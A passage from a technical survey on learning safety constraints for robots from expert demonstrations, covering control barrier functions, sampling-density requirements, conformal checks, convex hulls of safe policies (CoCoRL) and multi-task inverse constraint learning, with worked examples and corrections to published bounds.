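Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a point moving in a plane, with both coordinates required to stay at or below 1. The expert circled the origin at radii between 0.27 and 0.33, and made short runs back towards this band from both sides. The recorded states had a spacing of 0.0167, and the layer points had a spacing of 0.0333. The margins were 0.1 for the inner states, 0.3 for the layer and 0.01 for the barrier inequality. At samples that only just met these margins, the slope of h could be at most 6 at the inner states and 9 in the layer. The slope limit for the barrier inequality was 0.6.

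The conditions held at every sample, but the check used only the slope at each sample. The proof requires the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around that sample. A function that is flat at the samples and steep between them could pass the check and still violate the barrier inequality.

The certified set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.4, a tiny part of what the rule permits. The hole in the middle was safe too, but the method had labelled points there as unsafe. Robey and colleagues describe how to recover such holes. A robot that starts in the hole has to cross the ring to reach danger, and the filter can hold it in the ring once it arrives. Including the hole would add about half the ring's area to the usable region. In simulation, even runs that started well outside D moved into the ring, although the theorem does not cover them.

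The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a valid but usually very loose upper bound on the slope of h. The barrier inequality also involves the gradient of h, and in 2020 Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound how fast that gradient changes except by sampling. A neural barrier's certificate may therefore be deterministic in form but depend on an estimated constant.

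Robey and colleagues also trained neural barriers to keep two simulated aircraft at least 0.5 units apart. The six-dimensional state consisted of two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. They trained one barrier on trajectories from an automatic controller started at 400 random positions, and another on trajectories from people playing a web game. In every test, both barriers steered the aircraft apart, including in head-on approaches that would otherwise have ended in a collision. They do not report checking the density conditions for this experiment, and they used the known distance rule to choose the unsafe points.

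### The price of density

Suppose the certified region is an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and every state must be within 0.05 of a sample, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Each sample then covers a cube with sides of length 0.1, so a perfect grid needs 10ⁿ points. The number of cells in Chou and colleagues' obstacle maps also grows exponentially with dimension.

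Random samples leave gaps and overlaps, so more of them are needed. If we divide the cube into K = 20ⁿ cells with sides of 0.05 and every cell contains a sample, then every state is within 0.05 of a sample. By the same argument as for the slabs of the greenhouse box, N uniform draws miss at least one cell with probability at most K·e^(−N/K), which is no more than δ if N ≥ K ln(K/δ).

| State dimensions | Points on a perfect grid | Uniform random draws sufficient for δ = 0.05 |
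|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about 3,600 |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 2.4 million |
| 6 | 1 million | about 1.3 billion |

Here δ is the chance that the sample fails to cover the cube. A computer can check the coverage afterwards, and if the sample does cover the cube, the guarantee is again deterministic. But experts do not visit states uniformly, so covering the rarest cells with demonstrations could take far longer.

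The number of grid points depends as much on the steepness of the functions as on the size of the region. Since r can be at most m/L, the grid needs (L/2m)ⁿ points. Doubling L or halving the margin m multiplies this number by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

Robey and colleagues reply that demonstrations concentrate on the part of the state space where good behaviour takes place, so there is less to cover. If that region is half as wide in each of six dimensions, the grid shrinks from a million points to 15,625, though the number of points still grows exponentially with the dimension.

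The points don't always have to come from demonstrations. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, point out that with exactly known dynamics and a simple set of available commands, a formula can give the command that best satisfies the barrier inequality. A computer can then test the inequality at states no expert visited. If the safety rule is also known, the million points require computing time instead of demonstrations, and the expert mainly shows where a safe command is likely to exist. If the rule is unknown, only demonstrations can show that a region is safe to enter.

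### Driving from a camera

Real robots have imperfect models and must estimate their state. The robust version of the method assumes known limits on both errors and subtracts an allowance for each from the barrier inequality. The allowance for model error is the slope of h times the largest error in the predicted motion. The allowance for state-estimation error is the slope of the inequality's remaining terms times the largest error in the estimated state.

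The density condition changes too. Let e be the largest estimation error, L_Y the rate at which measurements can change with the state, and b a limit on how much the barrier inequality varies over time. L_q now refers to changes in the measurement, such as a camera image. The condition becomes

**γ_dyn ≥ L_q·L_Y·(r + e) + b.**

More demonstrations reduce r but not e. If e alone makes the right-hand side too large, no amount of data will produce a certificate, and the engineer needs a better estimator or a smoother barrier.

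In the 2024 journal version, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned controller steered, while a built-in controller handled the speed. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the car's sideways distance from its path and its heading error. Describing the car relative to its path, rather than by its position on the map, reduced the data needed for learning.

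The expert was an automatic controller that knew the exact state, and the training data came from a left turn on one course. Lindemann and colleagues had no simple way to sample a layer around these data, so they used the outermost recorded states instead. They labelled 40 per cent of the recorded safe states as unsafe because these were rarely among the 200 nearest neighbours of other states. The barrier was a small neural network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons.

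Two experiments compared the car's largest sideways deviation with the expert's from many starting positions, on the training course and on a new one. In the first, the controller had the exact state, and one run on the new course ended in a collision. In the second, a larger network estimated the sideways distance from dashboard-camera images. The gap to the expert widened, unsurprisingly, since the expert still had the exact state. On the new course, the robust barrier did better than one trained without allowances for error.

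These results do not test the certificate. Lindemann and colleagues write that it was difficult to satisfy all the conditions in this problem, so they adjusted the settings until the car drove satisfactorily. In the camera experiment, they assumed an estimation error of up to 0.5 and used a margin γ_dyn of 0.01, so the conditions would require L_q·L_Y to be below 0.02 even with unlimited data. They observed errors above 0.5 when the car was more than 2 units from its path, but allowing for those errors left the learner with no feasible barrier. The 2021 preprint had assumed an error of only 0.1.

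### Checking random states instead of covering them

Several papers from 2025 replace the net of points with a statistical test. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) trains a neural barrier on demonstrations and then checks it on random states held back from training. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to bound the errors on fresh data from the same source. For each of the three requirements, it calculates by how much each held-out state meets or misses it, and takes a value near the worst. If that value is a violation, the learner retrains with it as a new margin.

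The number of checks needed is the same whether the state has two dimensions or sixty. If a requirement failed on more than a share ε = 0.01 of states, 299 random checks would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time, just as the courier walks might all miss E1. So if all 299 checks pass, we have 95 per cent confidence that the requirement fails on at most 1 per cent of states.

*CPED-NCBFs* states its theorem with this confidence for all three requirements together, but the theorem's condition limits the chance of a misleading sample to 5 per cent for each requirement separately. The chance that at least one of the three samples is misleading could therefore be nearly 15 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent among the requirements fixes this and raises the required number of clean checks to 408 for each. The checks must also use fresh samples, because a held-out set no longer provides an independent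 test once the learner has retrained on margins taken from it.

The resulting guarantee is much weaker than the one from a net, because it allows the barrier inequality to fail on 1 per cent of states, which may all be in one region. In a six-dimensional unit cube, a smaller cube with sides of 0.46 takes up about 1 per cent of the volume. A grid with a spacing radius of 0.05 would place thousands of points in the smaller cube, while 299 random checks would place about three there on average and would miss it about one time in twenty.

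The filtered robot may also visit such a region more often than the random checks did. The earlier bound H × C × ε still applies, with C now the largest ratio of the robot's visit frequency to the sampling frequency. For a run of 500 control steps with a ratio of 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the chance of meeting a bad state is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take about 60,000 clean checks. That is far fewer than a net needs in six dimensions, but someone would have to justify the ratio of 2.

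MS and colleagues compared their barrier with one trained using fixed margins, on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area:

| Training samples | Unsafe runs, fixed margins | Unsafe runs, conformal margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The conformal margins helped most when data were scarce, because the large held-out errors made the barrier more cautious. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margins did slightly better.

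*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses errors on held-out data to correct a learned safety function after training. Subtracting a constant from the function shrinks the certified set until a state inside it is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) applies a conformal test across a robot's workspace to a barrier function and to a Lyapunov function that certifies that the motion settles at its target. Both guarantees are again probabilities over randomly drawn states.

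Other researchers keep the deterministic guarantee but avoid sampling. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) bounds a network's output over a whole box of states. If the bounds show that the barrier conditions hold, the whole box is certified. If they are too loose to establish this, the program splits the box and tries again. Training includes this check, and its certified sets were larger than those of earlier neural barriers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) develops the same general approach for larger networks.

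This kind of verification can use large boxes where the function is far from violating a condition and small ones only where it is close, whereas a uniform net has the same spacing everywhere. But the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the dimension. *SEEV* (2024) verifies networks made of linear pieces exactly and tries to reduce the number of pieces it checks, because checking every piece is the main computational bottleneck. It describes exact verification as still intractable for high-dimensional systems.

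## Planning within mixtures of demonstrated safe policies

A net of recorded states becomes impractically large as the number of state dimensions grows. Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each expert's whole policy as a single point. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), infers the constraints of a constrained MDP from safe policies with different, unknown rewards, without a model of the dynamics. Its safety theorem holds even if the experts perform their tasks badly, as long as they perform them safely.

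### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

A feature is a number attached to each state and action, such as 1 if the robot is stepping onto C2 and 0 otherwise. A policy's feature expectations are the expected totals of its d features over a run, usually with later steps discounted. Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the learner doesn't know. A policy's expected cost is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which leads to a short proof:

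1. Take k demonstrated policies and any one constraint. Each policy's expected cost is at most the threshold.
2. Before each run, pick one of the policies at random with fixed probabilities and follow it to the end. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average of the policies' own.
3. The mixture's expected cost is therefore a weighted average of numbers that are all at most the threshold, so it cannot exceed the threshold either.

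These weighted averages make up the convex hull of the demonstrated feature expectations. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe, even if it isn't a mixture, because the cost depends only on feature expectations. This holds for all the constraints at once, and the learner doesn't need to know their weights, their thresholds or how many there are. It holds even with one demonstration, when the hull is a single point. This is the tightest-fit rule applied to policies instead of cells.

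Suppose, as before, that each step onto a rotten cell costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, with no discounting. The two features are the expected numbers of visits to C1 and to C2, so the true safe set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). A courier who always takes the detour is at the first corner, one who crosses C1 in a tenth of runs is at the second, and one who crosses C2 in a tenth of runs is at the third. Mixtures of these three policies cover the whole safe set, so the robot may now cross C1 in 3 per cent of runs and C2 in 5 per cent, even though nobody has demonstrated this.

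The robot must choose one policy at the start of each run and keep to it. Suppose one courier goes north from A2 and then along row 3, while another goes east to B2 and then north. The first courier never reaches B2, so that courier's policy could specify any move there, including east. A robot that follows the second courier's policy to B2 and then switches to the first courier's policy could walk onto C2, which neither courier enters.

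The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the real rule limits how much weight crosses row 3 and no feature measures weight, the hull can contain policies that break the rule. Using one feature for every state-action pair removes this risk, because every cost on states and actions is then a weighted sum of features. But the courier floor would need sixty features instead of two, and filling a hull in sixty dimensions takes far more demonstrations.

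A planner can search for a policy and a set of mixing weights together, requiring the policy's feature expectations to equal the weighted average of the demonstrations'. For a small constrained MDP with known dynamics, this is a linear programme. Alternatively, the planner can turn the flat sides of the hull into inequalities and pass these to any algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. This second method is practical only with few features, because a hull of 200 points has at most 19,700 sides in four dimensions but can have about 2.3 billion in ten.

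### No larger set is safe without another assumption

Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is maximal, meaning that no learner can safely permit a policy outside it on this evidence alone. A hyperplane separates any policy outside the hull from all the demonstrated ones, and because costs are linear in the features, that hyperplane could be the real constraint. The demonstrations can't rule this out, because the experts' rewards are unknown and could be the same for every policy, in which case any choice would be optimal. Chou and colleagues could infer more from a courier's detour only because they knew what the courier was trying to minimise.

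The hull can exclude policies that seem obviously safe. Suppose the only feature is visits to C2, and two couriers average 0.04 and 0.1 visits per run. The hull contains only policies that average between 0.04 and 0.1 visits, so it excludes the policy of never stepping on C2. A person knows that staying off rotten boards is safe, but the learner has no information that visits are harmful. The demonstrations are consistent with a rule that requires someone to inspect C2 at least once in 25 runs.

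If an engineer also assumes that no feature ever lowers a cost, a policy is safe whenever some policy in the hull has at least as much of every feature. The certified range then becomes 0 to 0.1. Adding more couriers between 0.04 and 0.1, however many, would not have extended the certified range.

### What a learned reward cannot guarantee

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Lindner and colleagues give two propositions that show why this reward may not penalise unsafe actions strongly enough to stop a planner from taking them.

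The first concerns policies that randomise. With a threshold of 0.1, the best courier takes the shortcut through C2 in one run out of ten. For this mixture to be optimal under an ordinary reward with no constraint, the shortcut and the detour must earn the same, since otherwise the courier would do better by always taking the better route. But then always taking the shortcut is also optimal, and its expected cost is ten times the threshold. So even with perfect data, no reward that explains the demonstrations can exclude the unsafe policy.

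The other proposition also gives the learner each task's reward. The learner looks for a single penalty that, added to all the rewards, explains every expert's behaviour, but such a penalty may not exist. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 on ordinary deliveries and −3 on urgent ones, so taking the shortcut raises the total reward by 2 or 6. The best safe courier uses it in one run out of ten in both cases. Explaining this behaviour requires a penalty for C2 of exactly 2 on ordinary deliveries and exactly 6 on urgent ones. A planner that applies a penalty of 2 to both sends every urgent delivery over the rotten boards, while a penalty of 6 keeps ordinary deliveries off the shortcut entirely, which is safe but leaves their allowance unused.

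Kim and colleagues note that this second result does not apply to their method, which scales the learned constraint separately for each task. Here the factors would be 2 and 6.

Both examples rely on a threshold above zero. If the threshold is zero and costs are never negative, one sufficiently large penalty keeps every task with bounded rewards safe. Lindner and colleagues thus prove only that inverse reinforcement learning fails in some constrained MDPs. Their result doesn't conflict with *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth reduce constraint inference with a known reward to inverse reinforcement learning. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, Hugessen's account of that work, describes the two problems as equivalent for a broad class of constraints. In simulation, the reduction did as well as or better than methods that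 solve a constrained MDP.

### How many optimal experts fill the hull

Further experts only reduce regret. Lindner and colleagues bound how many it takes when each expert is exactly optimal, the learner knows the experts' feature expectations exactly, and all rewards, including the new task's, are independent draws from one distribution. Let N be an upper limit on the number of corners of the true safe set. The robot loses any reward at all on the new task with probability at most δ if the number of experts satisfies

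**k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N).**

For 100 corners and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 15,200 demonstrations. The proof has four steps:

1. The reward is linear in the features, so one of the best safe policies for any task is at a corner of the true safe set.
2. If an earlier expert demonstrated the corner that is best for the new task, the hull contains it and the robot loses nothing.
3. Suppose a given corner is best for a random task with probability p. The chance that the new task needs it and none of the k experts showed it is p(1 − p)ᵏ.
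4. This is at most δ/N for every corner. If p is at most δ/N, that is immediate. If p is larger, the k in the theorem makes (1 − p)ᵏ at most δ/N. Summing over N corners gives δ.

If several corners tie for best, the proof needs a rule for which one the expert picks, but ties have probability zero when rewards come from a continuous distribution.

The theorem is correct but requires about twenty times as many demonstrations as needed. The sum over corners has the same form as the expected missing mass for the floor with no assumed structure, with corners in place of cells. It is therefore at most N/(e·k), and 736 experts are enough. In the worst case that Berend and Kontorovich (2011) construct in *The Missing Mass Problem*, 727 experts still leave more than a 5 per cent chance of lost reward.

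The δ here averages over both the recorded experts and the new task. A PAC guarantee would limit the share of new tasks with any loss to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded experts. If a given set of corners contains the best corner for more than a share ε of tasks, the probability that none of the k experts chose a corner in that set is at most e^(−εk). Since there are at most 2ᴺ such sets, (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε experts are enough, which is 1,447 for 100 corners and ε = δ = 0.05.

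The number of corners can be enormous, though. For a fixed number of features d, a region with n flat sides can have a number of corners that grows like n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. With δ = 0.05 this gives:

| Features | Flat sides | Most corners possible | Experts, by the theorem | Experts, by missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | about 1,060 | 74 |
| 4 | 10 | 35 | about 4,580 | 258 |
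| 10 | 20 | 4,004 | about 904,000 | about 29,500 |
| 20 | 40 | about 40 million | about 16 billion | about 295 million |

Lindner and colleagues take n to be the number of constraints, which is too low. In the triangle, the single constraint supplies only one side. The other two exist because visit counts can't be negative. The environment's dynamics impose many such sides, which create corners even without a constraint. With one feature per state-action pair, each of the up to 4¹⁵ (about a billion) deterministic policies on the courier floor could be a separate corner.

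However, the proof counts only corners that are best for some task the firm might face. If ten corners include the best policy for every delivery, 74 experts are enough, regardless of the number of features.

### Experts who are safe but not optimal

The hull of optimal experts quickly fills the region because these experts are at its corners, and the region is the hull of its corners. Suppose each of the triangle's three corners is equally likely to be best for a task. After twenty optimal experts, the chance that any corner is still missing is less than one in a thousand. If the experts are instead spread evenly over the triangle, their hull misses on average 34 per cent of the triangle's area after twenty experts and 1.5 per cent after a thousand. This hull never reaches the corners, where the best policies are, so the robot may always lose a little reward.

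Experts can also fall between these extremes, using up an allowance exactly without being optimal. Reitzner, Schütt and Werner (2019), in *The convex hull of random points on the boundary of a simple polytope*, calculate how fast such points fill a flat-sided region. For k random boundary points in d dimensions, the volume their convex hull misses shrinks like k^(−d/(d−1)), compared with (ln k)^(d−1)/k for points in the interior. Ten times as many boundary experts therefore reduce the missing volume to about a hundredth in two dimensions, where it is an area, and about a thirteenth in ten.

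Curved regions can be even slower to fill from the inside, and a region with very many flat sides resembles a curved one. *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (2015) gives k^(−2/(d+1)) as the slowest order for the expected missing volume. At that rate, with ten features, halving the expected missing volume takes about 45 times as many experts.

Lindner and colleagues also give a theorem for noisily rational experts, who choose each policy with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. A parameter β measures how strongly they favour reward, and γ is the discount factor. The theorem sets the number of experts at

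**k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − e^(−βd/(1 − γ))).**

With 100 corners, δ = 0.05, ten features, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁴⁴ demonstrations. It also gives strange results at extreme values of β. As β grows, the experts become nearly optimal and the required number of demonstrations goes to infinity, although 736 perfectly optimal experts would be enough. At β = 0, the experts choose safe policies at random, and the required number is zero.

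The second oddity comes from a mistake in the proof, which treats a probability density as a probability. If experts choose from a continuous range of policies, the density at a corner can be high, but the probability that an expert chooses exactly that corner is zero, so no number of such experts can be expected to bring regret to exactly zero. The appendix also switches between d and d² in the exponent, and with d² the example would require more than 10⁴³⁴ demonstrations.

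A guarantee that allows a small loss of reward is easy to prove and more useful. Suppose each demonstration has probability at least p of landing close enough to any given corner that the difference in reward is negligible. Then ln(N/δ)/p demonstrations are enough to come close to all N corners with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 corners, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, about 7,600 demonstrations are enough. The hard part is then justifying the value of p, which may be tiny when there are many features.

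### When trajectories stand in for policies

A learner usually has to estimate an expert's feature expectations by averaging over recorded trajectories, and too little data can make the robot unsafe. If a courier crosses C2 in 10 per cent of all runs but happens to cross it in 14 of the 100 recorded runs, the estimated hull extends beyond the true safe set.

Lindner and colleagues bound this effect. They state that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any of the n thresholds by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each expert contributes more than d · ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)) trajectories. The appendix does not support this formula. With features and weights scaled to at most 1, the total discounted cost of a run can vary over a range of d/(1 − γ). The concentration inequality in the proof uses the square of that range, but the appendix leaves it unsquared. The corrected requirement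 is

**d² · ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)**

trajectories per expert, which is larger by a factor of d/(1 − γ).

Consider an example with ten features, ten constraints, 200 experts, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, a largest possible cost of 100 and an allowed excess of ε = 1. The published formula gives 530 trajectories per expert, and the corrected one gives about 53,000. 530 can be too few. Suppose an expert's trajectories cost either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the threshold is 50. The average cost of 530 trajectories has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it overestimates the expected cost by more than 1 roughly a third of the time. The hull then contains a point that violates the constraint by more than ε, far more often than the permitted 5% of the time.

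More trajectories from each expert reduce ε and so make the robot safer. Adding experts enlarges the hull, but each one adds another estimate that might be wrong, so every expert must supply more trajectories. The increase is small because it is logarithmic in the number of experts. Going from 200 experts to 2,000 raises the number of trajectories needed from each by about 22 per cent.

### Tests on grids and roads

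Lindner and colleagues ran the grid-world experiments on 10 × 10 grids with 100 random seeds. Each grid had 20 goal cells that gave reward and 10 limited cells with a cap on how often the agent could visit them. The experiments compared CoCoRL with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning. The first inferred a separate reward from each demonstration and averaged these rewards, the second split each inferred reward into a task-specific part and a shared part, and the third was given the task rewards and inferred only the shared penalty.

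They tested each method on the original tasks, on new tasks, and in environments with changed dynamics. CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits and earned more reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The alternatives often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies, as expected from the two propositions. Even the method that was given the rewards had to find a single penalty that suited every task.

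Safety carries over to new dynamics because the constraint limits feature expectations, regardless of the process that produces them. Suppose policies in the hull average between 0 and 0.1 visits to C2 per run, and the floor becomes slippery, so a robot leaving C3 slides into C2 one time in twenty. A courier who used the shortcut in a tenth of runs would average 0.145 visits, which is unsafe. A planner given the new slip rate can stay within the hull by taking the shortcut in only one run out of nineteen.

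The regret bound does not carry over in the same way. If no courier had visited C2, the hull would contain only policies with zero visits. On the slippery floor no delivery meets that standard, even though the true threshold would allow several.

The same problem arose in the driving experiments when demonstrations were few. Lindner and colleagues had the car stand still whenever CoCoRL found no policy inside the inferred safe set. This adds an assumption that a stationary car breaks no rule, which has to be known independently because the theorem guarantees safety only inside the hull. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return, and the learned constraints led to safe driving, including on new tasks and under changed dynamics.

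Lindner and colleagues built the driving hull from only four safety features, leaving out the other quantities in the simulated car's task. This kept the number of dimensions low and let the car do things that no expert had done.

### Does the learner only replay its experts?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it makes the learner replay previous expert behaviour, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may be extremely suboptimal on a new task.

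In one common case, mixing demonstrated policies gives the robot no advantage over copying the best one. If the new reward is linear in the features that define the hull and the dynamics have not changed, the best point in the hull is always one of its corners, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. As Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, the robot could simply calculate each expert's reward on the new task and copy the expert with the highest. The robot therefore cannot do anything useful on the new task unless at least one expert did.

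The objection is weaker when the hull covers only the features that affect safety. Suppose the robot has to deliver to a cell that no courier visited. If the only features are visits to C1 and C2, the new route is permitted as long as its expected visits lie within the triangle. The robot's reward depends on other things, so it can plan something new. The driving experiments used this freedom. On the slippery floor, too, replaying a courier's policy would have been unsafe, so the planner had to find a different one.

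This freedom requires someone to know that the other features don't matter for safety. The maximality theorem shows that every improvement on the hull needs similar knowledge. Kim and colleagues assume that the learner knows each expert's reward and a class of possible constraints that contains the real one, which lets them bound how well the learner performs compared with the expert. Papadopoulos and Vouros, in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, also assume observable rewards, and they let the learner be less cautious and choose higher-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps.

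The better assumption depends on what the engineer knows. CoCoRL suits a firm that can list everything that might make a delivery dangerous but doesn't know why its couriers choose their routes. A firm that set the couriers' tasks itself knows the rewards, and would waste that knowledge by treating every untried mixture of features as forbidden.

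## Learning one shared constraint from many tasks

A firm that set its couriers' tasks can work out what an unrestricted planner would have done on each one. Multi-task inverse constraint learning, a method from Kim and colleagues, compares that with what the experts did. The learner searches a class of candidate constraints. It can start by permitting everything and add prohibitions as evidence comes in, so too little data can leave it unsafe.

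### A planner against a constraint

The method is a game between two programs, a policy player and a constraint player. In each round, the policy player finds the highest-reward policy whose expected cost under the current candidate constraint is no greater than the expert's. The constraint player then picks the candidate under which the policies found so far have the highest expected cost compared with the expert's.

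Suppose the couriers use their four routes from A2 to E2 equally often. With no constraint yet, the planner goes straight along row 2 and enters B2, C2 and D2 on every run. The couriers enter B2 and D2 on half their runs and never enter C2, so a cost on C2 best separates the planner from the couriers. In the next round the planner has to take a detour. If it takes row 1, it enters C1, which no courier enters, and the constraint player adds a cost there too. If it takes row 3, which is just as short, C1 never gets a cost.

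Kim and colleagues prove that after N rounds at least one of the planner's policies earns at least as much reward as the expert, while its expected cost under the real constraint exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. Here T is the number of steps in a run. ε̄ is the constraint player's average shortfall per step, compared with the best single candidate chosen in hindsight. The proof has four steps:

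1. The planner's cost limit is always the expert's own cost under the current candidate. The expert's policy is therefore always allowed, and the planner finds one that earns at least as much.
2. For the same reason, the planner's policy never costs more than the expert's under the candidate of that round. The constraint player's score is at most zero every time.
3. By the definition of ε̄, no fixed candidate can then have an average score above ε̄T.
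4. The real constraint is one of the candidates. On average over the rounds, the planner's real cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T, and at least one round does no worse than the average.

This works even if the expert is not optimal. The theorem does not identify the good round, but a robot can instead pick one of the N policies at random before each run. This mixture also earns at least the expert's reward, and its cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T.

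For standard algorithms ε̄ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so this safety margin depends on computing time. The theorem does not include the number of demonstrations because it treats the expert's expected cost under every candidate as known. The early rounds also produce policies that break the rule, as the walk through C2 did, so these rounds should be run in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues criticise related methods for exploring online, where the violations can be real.

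### Why one task forbids too much

Many reinforcement learning programs use entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness that makes the planner try every reachable action now and then. On the courier floor, such a planner sometimes enters A1, B1, D1 and E1. The couriers never do, so the constraint player can raise its score by putting a cost on each of these cells. The learner ends up permitting only the nine cells that the couriers used, which is again the tightest fit.

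A planner without the bonus causes the opposite problem. It chooses its path only by reward, so unvisited cells that offer no advantage on this task stay permitted even if they are unsafe.

Kim and colleagues respond by adding tasks that have different rewards but share the same dynamics and constraint. The learner first discards every candidate constraint that gives any recorded expert a cost above a common limit, which they set at zero. If one courier fetches a battery from A1, for example, no remaining candidate can put a cost on A1 alone. In each round, the planner then solves all K tasks, and the constraint player compares the planner's policies with the experts' across all of them.

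Extra tasks can also reveal dangers. Suppose E1 is rotten too, and one task in a hundred puts a valuable parcel there, which the couriers leave alone. Until the record includes such a task, a planner that does not explore never enters E1, so nothing leads the constraint player to put a cost on it. Without one, the robot, which is bolder than the earlier cautious one, falls the first time someone offers it that parcel. It takes 299 tasks to be 95 per cent sure that the record includes such a task, the same as the number of walks that gave the cautious robot access to a sound E1.

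### When experts reveal the whole constraint

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint works on new tasks. The geometric condition allows the constraint to be identified exactly. Like Lindner and colleagues, they represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies for the |S||A| state-action pairs. The constraint is a flat surface that separates the safe points from the unsafe ones.

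In two dimensions, the achievable policies form a polygon, and the constraint is a straight line across it. One expert on the line gives a single point, which leaves the line's angle unknown. A second expert elsewhere on the line determines the angle, and the cost vector is perpendicular to the line through both points. An expert whose task gave no reason to approach the limit lies off the line, so using that expert's point to draw the line would give the wrong angle.

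In general, the condition requires |S||A| distinct optimal experts, each of whom would have earned more without the constraint. No expert may be a mixture of the others or lie on the polygon's edge, where the dynamics rather than the constraint might explain the expert's choice. The courier floor would require 60 such experts, and a ten-by-ten maze with four moves 400.

Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong, and they are stronger than they look. When the reward is linear in the visit frequencies, the best safe policy normally lies at one end of the line, where it meets the polygon's edge. A point in the middle can be optimal only if the whole line is equally good, so the reward arrow must be at right angles to the line. A learner that knows this reward can then work out the line's direction from a single expert, and a variety of tasks adds nothing. The ban on mixtures is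 also too weak in four dimensions, because the corners of a square satisfy it but all lie in one plane.

### How many tasks are enough on average

The statistical condition gives up on exact recovery. It assumes that the recorded tasks and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. For each of |F| candidate constraints, the learner has to estimate how much more the planner's policy costs than the expert's, averaged over all possible tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the truth if the number of tasks K is of the order of

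**ln(|F|/δ) × (2T)²/ε².**

A concentration inequality bounds the chance that one candidate's average over K tasks is off by more than ε. Summing these bounds over all the candidates produces the logarithm in the formula. With the hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives about 990 tasks for 1,000 candidates, runs of 100 steps, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 20.

That constant is not quite 1. The proof in Kim and colleagues' appendix implies 530 tasks, but it assumes that the difference between two policies' costs varies over a range of 2T, which is true if each step costs between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1, which doubles the range and quadruples the requirement to about 2,120 tasks.

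The number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a flexible class can have an enormous number of them. The following figures use the same tolerance and again set the constant to 1:

| Class of constraints | Candidates | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A short list | 1,000 | 990 |
| One rectangular block in a ten-by-ten maze | 3,025 | 1,101 |
| Any set of cells on the fifteen-cell floor | 32,768 | 1,339 |
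| Any set of cells in a ten-by-ten maze | about 10³⁰ | 7,231 |
| A network with 1,000 weights, each taking one of 100 values | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 461,000 |

Kim and colleagues' maze experiment had ten tasks. For ten tasks, 1,000 candidates and 100 steps, the formula gives a tolerance of 199, and the largest possible difference in cost is 200. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing for an experiment of that size, even with a modest list of candidates.

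### From estimates to a safe policy

The main theorem uses these estimates to give a guarantee for new tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned constraint yields policies whose average real cost is at most ε̄T + 3εT above the experts' and whose average reward is at most 2εT below theirs.

The symbol ε has different meanings in the lemma and the theorem. In the lemma it is an amount of total cost, such as 20 over a run. The theorem's proof divides costs by T, so its ε is a tolerance per step, here 20/100 = 0.2. The proof also uses ε as the share of new tasks on which the learned constraint forbids what the expert does. Putting 20 into the theorem would give an excess of 3 × 20 × 100 = 6,000, thirty times the largest possible difference. With ε = 0.2, the 990 tasks guarantee an average excess of at most 60, plus ε̄T. Reducing the 60 to 20 takes about 8,900 tasks.

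The reward half of the theorem needs far fewer tasks. The learner keeps only candidate constraints that permit every recorded expert. If a candidate would forbid more than a fifth of future experts, the chance that it permits the experts in all K recorded tasks is at most 0.8ᴷ. Summed over 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such candidate remains after 50 tasks is less than 5 per cent. So the learner soon becomes about as useful as the experts, and most of the tasks are needed to make it safe.

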